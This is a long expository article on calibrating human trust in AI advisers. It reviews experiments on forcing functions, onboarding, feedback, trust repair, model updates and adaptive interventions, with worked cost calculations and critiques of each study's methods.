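Slowing acceptance takes time, but sometimes less than designers expect. The veterinary radiologists who judged first took about as long as the others, perhaps because they had to examine the X-ray either way. Deciding first may therefore add little time when the user would do the work anyway. But a fixed wait always adds its full length, and writing an estimate adds time for someone who would otherwise have copied the answer.

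Irritation can lead people to switch a feature off or use another product. Of the 12 people Ghosh and colleagues interviewed, one complained that the what-if question interrupted their thinking, and another found the assumptions question more annoying than helpful. But six preferred the assumptions question, four preferred the what-if question, and only one preferred no question. Some users evidently welcome a prompt that structures a difficult review.

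Habituation is the weakening of a response to something repeated. A user who always answers "yes" to "Have you checked this?" may start clicking before reading. The experiments were too short to test this properly. Buçinca and colleagues had people answer 13 questions with each design, including one for practice, and Ghosh and colleagues gave participants five tasks. Ghosh's participants examined more assumptions on average than the one required, but the researchers had offered a bonus for good feedback.

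A team can watch for habituation by recording how long users spend on a prompt and how often they change their answer after it. If both fall over several weeks while the AI's error rate stays the same, the prompt is probably losing its effect. Showing the prompt less often and having it ask about the particular answer may help more than rewording it.

The risk of new under-reliance grows with the AI's accuracy. In the meal experiment, forcing raised success by 19 points on questions the AI got wrong and seems to have lowered it by about 5 points on those it got right. If those effects hold, forcing improves overall success only when the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. This threshold is rough because the 5-point drop is an estimate and could be due to chance. Under-reliance is not inevitable, since payment and feedback increased people's acceptance of right answers in the third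 puzzle experiment.

### When a ten-second pause pays for itself

Accuracy treats all mistakes as equally bad, but accepting a wrong answer can cost far more than rejecting a right one. A pause of *t* seconds saves time overall if

$$e\,\Delta o\,L > t + (1-e)\,\Delta u\,R$$

Here *e* is the share of answers that are wrong, Δ*o* is the fall in over-reliance, and *L* is the time a user loses by accepting a wrong answer instead of catching it. The rise in under-reliance is Δ*u*, and *R* is the time a user loses by rejecting a right answer.

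Suppose the pause lasts ten seconds, the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and over-reliance falls by 16 points, as in the meal experiment. The pause then prevents 0.10 × 0.16 = 0.016 accepted errors per answer, or about one every 63 answers. Those 63 pauses take about ten and a half minutes, so the pause is worthwhile if an accepted error is worse than losing that much time. If the pause also makes people reject an additional 5% of the right answers, and each rejection wastes two minutes, an accepted error has to be worse than losing about 16 minutes.

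| AI's error rate | Break-even cost of an accepted error, pause alone | With extra rejections |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.5 minutes | 4.9 minutes |
| 10% | 10.4 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 1% | 104 minutes | 166 minutes |

An error on the freelancer's tax return could easily take three hours to put right, so the pause might be worthwhile even with a very accurate chatbot, but a clumsy sentence in an email would not justify it. For losses that aren't measured in time, the team can convert the pause into money. At £36 an hour, ten seconds cost 10p, and the 10.4-minute threshold becomes £6.25.

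The 16-point effect is an assumption, and each team should replace it with its own measurement, particularly because the one forced delay in the meal experiment lasted 30 seconds. If habituation shrank the effect to 4 points, the 10.4-minute threshold would rise to about 42 minutes.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing functions only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. Suppose an AI is wrong 1% of the time, but half of its errors fall among the 10% of answers with the lowest confidence. Within that group, 5% of answers are wrong. Ignoring extra rejections, a pause there saves time overall if an accepted error wastes more than about 21 minutes, compared with 104 minutes for a pause on every answer. The selective pause would not catch the other half of the errors, but users would see it only a tenth as often, which should also slow habituation.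 A product could instead pause when a user's trust seems too high, an approach covered in the section on adaptive systems.

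## First use, live updates and recovery from errors

The steps in the previous section act on one decision at a time. Over weeks of use, trust also depends on what the product told users at the start, which mistakes they noticed, and whether the system has changed since. Most of the evidence comes from single sessions, and *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) lists longer studies, including studies of software updates, as future work. One exception is *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), which followed people in three waves and raises the possibility that they drifted towards over-relying on AI for complex technical tasks.

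### How trust changes with experience

Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experimental design that separates a system's present reliability from its history. One group uses an aid whose accuracy falls from 100% to 80%, a second uses an aid that improves from 60% to 80%, and a third uses an aid that stays at 80%. All three aids end up equally reliable, so calibrated users would trust them equally by the end. Their survey also cites an experiment by Wiegmann and colleagues in which people judged an aid that had dropped from 100% to 80% to be less reliable than one that had been at 80% throughout. When an aid improved, people's ratings rose by less than its accuracy did.

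Slow learning can explain why people rated the improving aid too low, but not why they also rated the declining aid too low. If both periods were equally long and people averaged everything they had seen, they would put the improving aid at 70%, which is too low, and the declining aid at 90%, which is too high. Losing a perfect record therefore seems to lower people's ratings further. The survey also found that early interactions tend to be decisive, so a demonstration that shows new users only flawless answers may lead them to underrate the system once it makes mistakes.

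Users are partly right to give errors more weight than successes. Suppose a user thinks a new tool is equally likely to be right 95% of the time or 80% of the time. A wrong answer is four times as likely from the worse tool (20% against 5%), but a right answer is only about 1.19 times as likely from the better one (95% against 80%). So it takes about eight right answers to offset one mistake.

People also differ in how strongly they react to changes in reliability. In *Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation* (2014), Pop and colleagues had 225 people search for weapons in 200 X-ray images of luggage with an automated aid. Those who expected automation to be trustworthy responded more strongly, both when the aid became more reliable and when it became less reliable. The difference disappeared when the researchers changed what people saw as the cause of the aid's errors.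 Pop and colleagues conclude that attributing errors to outside circumstances helps people learn where an aid is more or less reliable.

Lost trust sometimes returns quickly. In two driving-simulator experiments reported in *The More You Know* (Kraus, 2019), trust grew over the first interactions, fell after a malfunction and then recovered. But *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) found that as few as five confidently wrong predictions lowered trust over many later interactions, mainly for the kind of input on which the system had failed. An older study by Lee and Moray, cited in the survey, may help reconcile these results. After a brief fault, trust and performance both dropped but soon recovered. A lasting fault reduced trust but not performance, because operators worked harder to compensate.

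All of this assumes that users notice the errors, and with chatbots they often can't. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people 30 two-option questions about science, logic, probability and general facts, then had them discuss five with an AI adviser. In the first four conversations, the adviser was always right, right half the time or always wrong. The fifth tested how much that record mattered. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

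| | Persuaded by an AI with a perfect record | Persuaded by an AI that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers shown | 67% | 21% |
| Correct answers not shown | 38% | 48% |

When participants weren't shown the correct answers, the AI's record made no significant difference to how much they relied on it. The questions were hard enough that a pilot group got only 47% right, so participants had little chance of spotting a bad argument. Even with feedback, reliance started high rather than building up gradually, and it fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. Participants had only five conversations, not weeks of use, and no real product is wrong every time. But if people can't detect an adviser that is always wrong, they are unlikely to detect one whose accuracy has slipped from 95% to 85%.

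### What to tell people before they start

Onboarding is the introduction a user gets before first using a system. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) models a user's understanding of an AI as a map that marks each input as one the AI can or can't handle. Users normally build this map from experience, but onboarding can fill in part of it beforehand. For example, it could tell the freelancer from the earlier sections that the chatbot handles domestic income well but often gets foreign income wrong. A general warning that "AI can make mistakes" wouldn't help her tell these cases apart, because it applies equally to every question.

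In an older driving study by Khastgir and colleagues, also in the survey, telling people what an automated vehicle could and couldn't do raised their trust in both a more capable and a less capable vehicle. It also reduced accidents with the less capable one. These drivers presumably also knew better when to take over, which makes their higher trust in a weak system less worrying than it would normally be.

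A newer experiment on medical AI found much smaller effects. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, 418 people in the UK each assessed 15 AI predictions about whether a skin lesion was melanoma. For each lesion, they saw a melanoma score, a score for the prediction's reliability, and a map of the areas that had influenced the AI. Before starting, they got one of five introductions. The first had no example predictions, the second had two confident examples, the third had two unconfident examples, and the fourth had one of each. The fifth had the same mix as the fourth, plus a warning that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photo of the same lesion could change the prediction a great deal.

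The researchers measured calibration as the distance between people's ratings and the AI's actual performance, using six benchmarks. Showing confident rather than unconfident examples made no difference. Compared with the introduction without examples, disclosing the limitation significantly affected calibration on three of the six benchmarks when people rated their trust in individual predictions, and on four when they estimated accuracy. It had no reliable effect on scores on a general trust questionnaire.

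| Share of the variation in calibration explained by | Trust questionnaire | Trust in individual predictions | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The introduction | 1.5% | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| The set of 15 cases | 12.4% | 30.6% | 33.1% |

The paper concludes that hands-on experience mattered more than the introduction, but the result in the second row may largely reflect the paper's method of measuring calibration. The AI's accuracy differed between the sets of cases, so someone who rates every set at about 70% will look well calibrated on a set where the AI was right 70% of the time and badly calibrated on one where it was right half the time, without having learned anything. The set of cases explained only 6.4% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves. Calibration also didn't improve over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising, since only the researchers knew the right diagnoses.

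The two studies differ in what people could do with the information. A driver can see fog or a sharp bend and take the wheel, but someone looking at a photo of a mole can't easily tell whether a small change in brightness would have reversed the prediction. Onboarding should therefore describe limits as conditions users can recognise, and tell them what to do when they meet one. Practice may also help, since the survey cites research in which a training phase improved calibration. The freelancer could try three sample questions, including one that the chatbot gets wrong in a typical way, and see the correct answers immediately.

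### Updating the reliability figure during use

A product can show a fixed accuracy figure or one that changes with conditions. Suppose an invoice reader is right on 95% of domestic invoices and 60% of foreign ones. If one invoice in ten is foreign, its overall accuracy is 91.5%. In a week when half are foreign, its accuracy falls to 77.5%, but a fixed display still shows 91.5%. In an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, which the survey describes, participants calibrated their trust better with updated reliability information than with a fixed figure.

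A live figure needs a steady supply of recent answers that someone has marked as right or wrong, and it has to average over some number of them. If the true accuracy is *p*, the standard error of the figure from the last *n* answers is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a system that is right 80% of the time, an accuracy figure based on the last 20 answers can easily be off by 18 points in either direction. With 200 answers the margin shrinks to about 6 points, but collecting them might take a month, and by then conditions may have changed again. If the team knows what causes the variation, it can avoid this problem by keeping a separate figure for each type of task. The invoice reader would show 95% beside a domestic invoice and 60% beside a foreign one.

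A wrong reliability figure does limited harm if users can see how well the system performs. The survey cites an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin in which people given false reliability information soon disregarded it and went by the accuracy they observed. Chatbot users who rarely learn the right answer can't correct a misleading figure this way.

### Feedback after use

Feedback can cover the system ("It read 46 of your 50 invoices correctly") or the user ("You accepted three of its four mistakes"). Feedback on the system helps people decide how much to rely on it, while feedback on the user shows them whether their own checking works. According to the survey, Lu and Sarter found that neither kind affected calibration, but feedback helped in several other experiments. In another, it was redundant when the system was performing well. Jones and colleagues' results suggest that feedback matters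 most where users can't otherwise see mistakes.

Users often learn the right answer long after the AI has given its own. The freelancer may learn her actual tax bill months after asking the chatbot, and by then she may have forgotten the chatbot's figure. A product could save the original answer and show it beside the final bill. Where possible, feedback should also cover answers that users rejected, because feedback on accepted answers alone can't reveal under-reliance.

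Without feedback, confidence can grow simply because someone has taken advice. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) describes a study in which 300 people planned four events, such as a camping trip and a dinner party. For the second and third events, half of them, chosen at random, received a plan written by GPT-4, from which the researchers had removed three important steps. Participants rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI before and after each event.

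The paper concludes that receiving advice raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves. The evidence is clearer for confidence in the AI, which ended up about a quarter of a standard deviation higher among those who got advice. Average self-confidence was no higher with advice, which seems to have slightly raised it in people who began unsure of themselves and slightly lowered it in people who began confident. Neither effect clearly lasted. Everyone planned the final event alone, and before it, people who had received advice were about as confident as those who had not.

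Plans made with the advice covered 55.5% of the steps in a model plan overall, compared with 43.5% for plans made without it. But people with advice included only 17.9% of the steps that the researchers had deliberately left out of the advice, compared with 24.7% for people without it. Participants rated their confidence immediately after submitting each plan, so they became more confident in the AI without learning what it had left out. The data are from 2024, but a newer model could produce the same effect by leaving out something less obvious.

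### Repairing trust after an error

After a mistake, a system can apologise, explain what went wrong or promise to do better. The experiments in the survey, many of them with robots or automated vehicles, gave conflicting results on which of these works. In one, apologising restored more trust than denying the error. In another, explanations and promises worked better than apologies alone. In two more, apologies had no detectable effect. Kim and Song found that a machine-like agent regained more trust by blaming outside causes, while a human-like agent regained more by accepting the blame.

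Esterwood and Robert measured different parts of trust separately and found that a robot's attempts to repair trust made it seem more benevolent and honest but did not change how capable people thought it was. This reaction is sensible, because an apology is not evidence of ability. A chatbot that apologises for every error will do so whether or not its makers have fixed the cause.

Whether a team should try to restore trust depends on what the error revealed. If the freelancer gives up on a chatbot that is right 95% of the time after one mistake in 20 answers, she has overreacted, and the team is justified in reminding her of its record. If the mistake exposed a continuing weakness with foreign income, she should trust the chatbot less on those questions and as much as before on others. The baggage-screening study suggests that telling her what kind of question caused the error can help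 her make that distinction.

If the team has fixed the fault, it can show the evidence, for example that the chatbot got 12 of 40 foreign-income questions wrong before the fix and 2 of 40 after it. A team that promises the error won't happen again, but hasn't tested the fix, is asking users to trust the system without evidence.

### When the model changes

Users learn when to trust a particular version of a model, and an update can make what they learned wrong, even if the new version is better. Suppose a tax assistant answers 60 questions about domestic income and 40 about foreign income. From experience, the user accepts every domestic answer and checks every foreign one, correcting any mistakes.

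| | Domestic answers right | Foreign answers right | AI alone | AI with the user's checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 60 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 80 | 100 |
| New version | 54 of 60 | 34 of 40 | 88 | 94 |

After an update, the AI gets eight more answers right, but the user ends up with six more mistakes because she is still checking the wrong ones. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) reports that updates have substantially reduced the joint performance of people and AI, which recovers as users revise their understanding of the system. The paper argues that "update opacity", users' inability to see what has changed, can slow this recovery.

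People may not notice an unannounced update. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath?*, had 252 people look for matches to portraits from the American Civil War, using one of two face-recognition models chosen at random for each portrait. After each search, participants judged whether the model had changed since the previous search, and they were right 48.9% of the time. They thought it had changed in 57% of the cases where it had and in 62% of those where it hadn't. Yet the newer model found 76% of the correct matches and returned 20 results on average, while the older one found 54% and returned 378.

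Simply announcing an update may not help users judge it, because people tend to assume that new versions are better. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested ways of showing what had changed. In it, 280 people corrected the moves of a software agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava on a grid. The agent was updated after each of five rounds, and most participants then compared the old and new versions side by side and chose one. The instructions warned them that updates could make the agent worse.

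When an update had made the agent worse overall, people who saw both versions replay the board they had just corrected chose the better version 42.0% of the time. People who saw both versions play a board where their scores differed most chose correctly 72.7% of the time. Replaying the corrected board can be misleading because an update may improve play on that board and worsen it on others. Participants found the two displays about equally satisfying.

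For a chatbot, the equivalent would be release notes that show old and new answers to the questions where they differ most, including ones where the new version does worse. This is harder than on a grid with a known score, and a company may be tempted to show only the improvements. Solomon and colleagues also cite research by Pareek and colleagues in which just telling people about an update helped repair trust after failures. Such a notice can therefore restore trust even when the new version doesn't justify it. The team should not present the old version's accuracy as the new one's before checking the new version with the methods in the section on measurement.

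Users may also object to losing a version they know. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), the backlash was strong enough that the company temporarily brought GPT-4o back for paying users. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) measured sentiment, rather than trust, in 668,063 Reddit posts about AI systems. It found a backlash around GPT-5, followed by a recovery around GPT-5.1.

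*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) reports that users complained about losing a tool they could depend on and the right to choose it. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and a more capable replacement did not make up for losing it. Keeping the old version available for a few weeks would let such users try both versions on their own tasks and find out which habits still work.

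## Systems that adapt to the user's trust

An adaptive feature responds to how much the current user trusts or relies on the system. For example, it might slow down someone who accepts everything and offer more evidence to someone who accepts nothing. One argument for adapting is that it could reduce workload. According to *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, having to monitor reliability information continually can give people more work.

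### The basic loop

An adaptive system repeats the same steps for every question.

```
for each question:
    t = estimate of the user's trust (0 to 1)
    p = estimate of the chance that the AI is right
    if t is well above p: warn, argue the other side, or pause
    if t is well below p: show supporting evidence
    otherwise: show the answer as usual
    observe what the user does and, if possible, whether the AI was right
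    update both estimates
```

Suppose the freelancer's trust in the tax chatbot is about 0.9, and the chatbot correctly answers 95% of questions about domestic income and 60% of those about foreign income. Only questions about foreign income trigger a warning.

Comparing trust with reliability is a simplification because a user with no better way to get the answer, as in the income experiment, should accept even a doubtful one.

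### Warnings for people who rely too much

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, judged trust from users' choices instead of measuring it directly, and took users' own ability into account. Participants flew a simulated drone along a road to look for potholes. At each checkpoint, they could use the drone's automatic inspection or examine the image themselves. The software counted a choice as over-trust if someone picked automatic inspection when a person would probably do better. It gave a warning if the current choice and at least one of the previous two counted as over-trust.

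The automatic inspection was right 90% of the time until a thunderstorm began, and 50% of the time after that. People who inspected images themselves during the storm were right about 86% of the time. Everyone could see an indicator of the drone's current reliability. One group got no warnings, and each of the other groups got a different kind of warning.

| Warning | Inspected manually, good weather | Inspected manually, storm | Right overall, storm |
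|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning sign | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |
| "This choice might not be a good idea" | 17% | 63% | 72% |

Without warnings, most people kept using the automatic inspection even though the indicator showed that its reliability had dropped. The written message changed behaviour most, perhaps because it mentioned the choice people were making. It also made people better at telling potholes from clear road, but the differences in accuracy between the five groups were not statistically significant. The analysis left out 78 of the 194 participants, who flew off course and didn't inspect enough checkpoints in time.

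The experiment shows that a well-timed warning can work when a constant display doesn't, but it doesn't show that the warning had to adapt to the user. Every automatic inspection during the storm counted as over-trust, so a rule that showed the message whenever someone chose automatic inspection in bad weather would have produced nearly the same warnings without tracking anyone's earlier choices. The experiment also didn't test whether the method helps people who rely on a system too little.

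A later system predicts whether a cue will help before showing it. Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, had people transcribe distorted text from images or hand each image to an AI. They trained a model on the choices of 151 people to predict the chance *r* that someone would hand over an image, with and without seeing the AI's confidence score. The system showed the score if it predicted that doing so would reduce the gap between *r* and the AI's chance of success, *p*, by enough.

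For example, suppose the AI has a 20% chance of reading an image correctly. The model predicts a 70% chance that the person will hand the image to the AI without seeing the score, and a 30% chance if they see it. Showing the score would cut the gap between the person's chance of relying on the AI and the AI's chance of being right from 50 points to 10, so the system shows it.

When the scores appeared at random, people made worse choices as the scores became rarer. When scores were shown selectively, 52 new participants did about equally well however many they saw. Showing scores selectively therefore reduced the number people needed, but the two groups were recruited separately rather than randomly assigned.

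The system's target of making *r* equal to *p* is also questionable. If the AI has a 70% chance of success on each image in a group and a person would have a 50% chance, the person should hand over all of them. The target would have the person hand over only 70%, which repeats User A's mistake of matching the average.

### Trust as a hidden state

A system can also plan several steps ahead, accounting for how its actions will change trust. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) did this with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a method for planning when part of the situation is hidden. The robot cleared three bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table while a person watched and could step in. The planner knew which objects remained but not how much the person trusted the robot, so it assigned a probability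 to each trust level from 1 to 7. It updated these probabilities after every move and chose actions to maximise the total expected reward, accounting for how each action would affect later trust.

The robot earned 3 points for moving the glass and lost 9 for breaking it. If the person stepped in, it got nothing. The model gives the chance that the person lets the robot continue as

$$P = S\bigl(b\,r_{\text{success}} + (1-b)\,r_{\text{failure}}\bigr), \qquad S(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

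where *b* is how likely the person thinks the robot is to succeed, which depends on trust. Someone who is 90% sure of the robot lets it take the glass 86% of the time, while someone who is 60% sure does so only 14% of the time. For a bottle, which earns 1 point and costs nothing if dropped, the figures are 71% and 65%. The planner can therefore learn much more about a person's trust from how they react to a risky move than from how they react to a safe one.

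In experiments with 201 people online and 20 in a laboratory, the robot never failed. The trust-aware robot moved the bottles first and the glass last, while one that ignored trust started with the glass. When the robot was trust-aware, people stepped in to take the glass 31% less often online and 71% less often in the laboratory, and its teams earned significantly more points. Average trust did not differ significantly between the two robots, so much of the benefit may have come from attempting the glass after trust had grown. A fixed rule to start with the safest object might have worked as well, but Chen and colleagues did not test one.

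### Learning which support to show

Another approach is to skip estimating trust and learn from experience which kind of help works. A contextual bandit is an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among several options, sees the reward for the one it chose, and learns which option is best in which situation. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". LinUCB, a common version, picks the option *a* with the highest value of

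$$\theta_a^{\top}x + \sqrt{x^{\top}A_a^{-1}x}$$

where *x* describes the current case. The first term is the reward the algorithm expects, using weights *θ<sub>a</sub>* learned from earlier cases. The second is a bonus for options it has rarely tried on similar cases, which *A<sub>a</sub>* keeps track of. Without this bonus, it might never discover that an option it had neglected was better.

Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, used bandit algorithms to choose the support each person saw. The reward was 0 if the person's final answer was right and −1 if it was wrong. In one task, 30 people classified 100 animal pictures, either alone, with a model's prediction or with a summary of other people's labels. The researchers had blurred different animals for different kinds of support, so no single kind was best throughout. A bandit that looked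 up similar earlier cases beat every fixed choice of support. In the other task, 50 people answered 60 exam questions with or without a language model that is now very old. The bandits did no better on average than always showing the model's answer, because most people did better when they saw it.

Each version of the picture task had only five participants. The gain also depended on people needing different support for different pictures, and the researchers had set up the task so that they would. So a team should check whether its users' needs really differ before building a similar system.

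Bandits can also learn whose opinion to follow. In *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, Henrique and Santos (2025) gave a bandit the facts of each case and the opinions of the person and the AI, and had it estimate the best answer. Their indicator marks an opinion as trustworthy if it matches that estimate. They define miscalibration as the total reward lost by not always following the best opinion, where the reward depended on the data.

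| Decision | Reward |
|---|---|
| Whether someone would want a second date | 1 if right, 0 if wrong |
| Risk that a released defendant breaks the terms of release | 100 minus the error in percentage points |
| Diagnosis from a colonoscopy video | 1 if right, −1 if wrong |

Following the bandit reportedly earned 10% to 38% more reward. On the colonoscopy data, doctors with AI help earned 5,979 of a possible 8,619 points, and the best bandit earned 7,858. This is equivalent to raising accuracy from 85% to 96%.

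These figures come from replaying old decisions, so they don't show whether anyone would follow the indicator. They may also be too optimistic, because the 8,619 diagnoses covered only 504 colonoscopy videos. Each video came up about 17 times, so the bandit may have partly learned to recognise individual cases. A different algorithm did best on each kind of data, and one of the three did worse than the doctors on the colonoscopies. A team would have to choose an algorithm before knowing which would do best.

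All these bandits need prompt feedback on whether each decision was right, but the freelancer's chatbot may not get it for months. Srinivasan and Thomason raise another problem with Bhatt and colleagues' approach, which assumes that a person will keep responding to a given kind of support in the same way. A few misleading explanations may make the person distrust the next one.

### Explanations and pauses timed by trust

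*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) adapted a simulated AI directly to users' self-reported trust. Each participant worked through 30 problems. For each one, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, gave a final answer, learned the right answer, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Laypeople answered school science questions with two options, and doctors chose among four diagnoses for synthetic patients. The well-calibrated version of the AI was right 71% of the time, and an overconfident version, which only the laypeople used, was right 64% of the time.

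The first experiment looked at how doctors' trust was related to their next decision when their initial answer differed from the AI's. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's misdiagnoses when their trust was high and 8% otherwise. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. These are correlations, so trust may not be the whole cause. A doctor who finds the cases hard might both trust the AI more and accept more of its mistakes.

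The researchers then tested whether the AI could offset this. When a user's trust was 4 or lower, the AI added a short explanation supporting its answer. When trust was 9 or 10, it added a counter-explanation, which gave one or two reasons its answer might be wrong. Other groups saw no explanations or saw them on every problem.

| Measure | Supporting explanations, low-trust moments | Counter-explanations, high-trust moments |
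|---|---|---|
| Reduction in the targeted error | 13–31% (under-reliance) | 10–23% (over-reliance) |
| Reduction in total inappropriate reliance | 9–38% | 19–36% |
| Improvement in final accuracy | 10–19% | 8–20% |

The ranges cover the three combinations of participants and AI. Total inappropriate reliance is the over-reliance rate plus the under-reliance rate, both counted only where the person and the AI initially disagreed. The 38% figure therefore applies to disagreements at moments of low trust, not to whole sessions. Using both kinds of explanation in the same session worked better than using either alone in the two combinations where the researchers tried it.

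Showing supporting explanations on every problem worked less well. It made doctors less accurate, and laypeople with low trust rejected more of the well-calibrated AI's correct answers. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people stopped trusting the explanations after seeing many misleading ones.

The researchers also tested pauses, but only with laypeople using the well-calibrated AI. Making people wait 10 seconds after seeing the AI's answer reduced over-reliance when trust was high. Showing a 10-second message that the AI was thinking did not help when trust was low, and the message was untrue because the AI did no extra reasoning. Participants who saw supporting explanations had to wait 15 seconds before deciding, so the wait may account for some of the explanations' effect.

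The last experiment replaced the simulation with a real language model, the small Llama 3.1 8B. The model answered each question ten times, and its most common answer became its recommendation. When trust was low, participants also saw one line of reasoning that led to this answer. When trust was high, they instead saw reasoning for the other answer, if any of the ten attempts had reached it.

| | No adaptation | Adapted to trust |
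|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected, low trust | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong answers accepted, high trust | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Final answer right, low or high trust | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Each condition in these experiments had only 30 laypeople or 20 doctors, and many of their decisions didn't count towards the main results. Twenty doctors made 30 diagnoses each, and the AI was wrong on about 174 of those 600. The 26% figure covers only the cases among those 174 where the doctor disagreed with the AI and had high trust. When the researchers averaged results by person, most conditions had fewer than ten people with enough decisions at low or high trust to calculate a rate. The percentages could therefore be quite different with other participants, and a few people with unusual habits could have affected them strongly.

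An explanation on one problem can change someone's trust on the next, so the groups may also have differed in who reached low or high trust. The comparison of low-trust moments across groups is therefore not fully randomised. A larger study that found the same improvement across all decisions would be more convincing.

### Estimating trust without asking

Most products can't ask for a trust rating after every answer, so Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to predict the ratings from the interaction alone. They developed their methods on 45 sessions and tested them on 30 others. One method kept a running score:

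$$\tau_t = r(2a_t - 1) + (1-r)\,\tau_{t-1}$$

Here *a<sub>t</sub>* is 1 if the AI's latest answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *r* sets how quickly the score changes. If *r* is 0.2 and the score starts at zero, a right answer raises it to 0.2, and a wrong answer after that lowers it to −0.04.

| Estimate | Correlation with stated trust | F1 for high trust | F1 for low trust |
|---|---|---|---|
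| AI's accuracy on the last five problems | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| AI's accuracy minus the user's | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Running score | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Running score weighted by AI confidence | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Regression trained on earlier sessions | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

F1 combines the share of high-trust (or low-trust) moments that a method finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. A method that finds half the moments and is wrong in half its alarms scores 0.5. None of the methods clearly did better than that, so they are too inaccurate to use for deciding when to intervene. This failure matters as much as the improvements in the earlier experiments, because those improvements all depended on participants stating their trust. There is no evidence that a product that can't ask its users could achieve the same results.

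The running score shows fairly clearly why such estimates fail. It weights mistakes and successes equally, but people often give mistakes more weight. It also treats all users alike, although *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites research in which changes in trust depended on what users had expected as well as on what happened. For example, an error may shock an enthusiast but only confirm a sceptic's opinion.

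The task would be even harder for ordinary chatbots. These methods used the correct answer to every problem, and participants saw those answers too. Without that feedback, an adviser's track record probably predicts people's trust poorly, as the experiment by Jones and colleagues suggests.

Richer data might help. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) looked for signs of over-reliance in 77 people's mouse movements and how often they switched windows. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) lists copying and pasting, and accepting information despite hesitation, among possible signs. But someone who pastes an answer may have checked it with a colleague first. As *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out, chat records show what users write next, but mostly not what they privately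 believe or later decide.

Predicting reliance may be more practical than predicting trust. Fukuchi and Yamada's model correctly predicted up to 81.6% of people's choices about whether to hand over an image. Prediction was easier because people repeated a single task with two options, and the model had a complete record of each person's earlier choices. A system that reads invoices might offer similar conditions, but a general chatbot doesn't.

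### Whether adapting beats a fixed design

Very few studies support the claim that adaptive features work better than static ones. Wischnewski and colleagues gave only two examples of adaptive calibration from the 96 papers they reviewed, the drone and the table-clearing robot. More recent experiments with live users bring the total to five.

| Experiment | Main comparison | Result of adapting |
|---|---|---|
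| Okamura and Yamada | Constant reliability indicator without warnings | More manual inspection, no significant gain in accuracy |
| Chen and colleagues | Robot that ignored trust | Fewer interventions and more points |
| Fukuchi and Yamada | Scores shown at random | Similar performance with fewer scores |
| Bhatt and colleagues | Same support every time | Better on pictures, no better on exam questions |
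| Srinivasan and Thomason | No explanations, or explanations every time | Mostly better than either |

Only the last two experiments found that an adaptive feature led to better decisions than the same feature shown constantly, and one of them, by Bhatt and colleagues, used bandit algorithms that didn't estimate trust. The evidence for adapting to trust therefore comes mainly from one paper, and its significance tests compared adaptive explanations with no explanations, not with constant ones. None of the five experiments followed people through weeks of ordinary use.

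### Objections

Repeatedly asking people to rate their trust may annoy them, and it might also change how they behave. Srinivasan and Thomason tested the second possibility, and the question seems to have made little difference over one session. People who rated their trust accepted 34.8% of wrong answers and rejected 40.7% of right ones, compared with 37.2% and 42.0% for people who didn't. In a real product, though, users might learn that a rating of 9 leads to a delay and start answering 8. A team could ask only occasionally, but then its estimate of users' trust would often be out of date.

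A system should use milder interventions when its estimates of trust are less accurate, because a wrong estimate can lead to the wrong intervention. Suppose trust is too high in 20 out of 100 decisions, and a method with an F1 of 0.5 finds ten of them and raises ten false alarms. If the system responds to each alarm with a 10-second pause, the false alarms waste 100 seconds. If it responds with a counter-explanation instead, some of the unneeded explanations may persuade already doubtful users to reject correct answers.

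High trust isn't necessarily a mistake. In their experiments, Srinivasan and Thomason intervened whenever trust was above 8, without comparing it with the AI's chance of being right on that problem. This was reasonable with an AI that was right about 70% of the time. With one that is right 98% of the time, the same rule would interrupt people whose trust is justified. The researchers suggest that future work compare trust with the system's actual trustworthiness.

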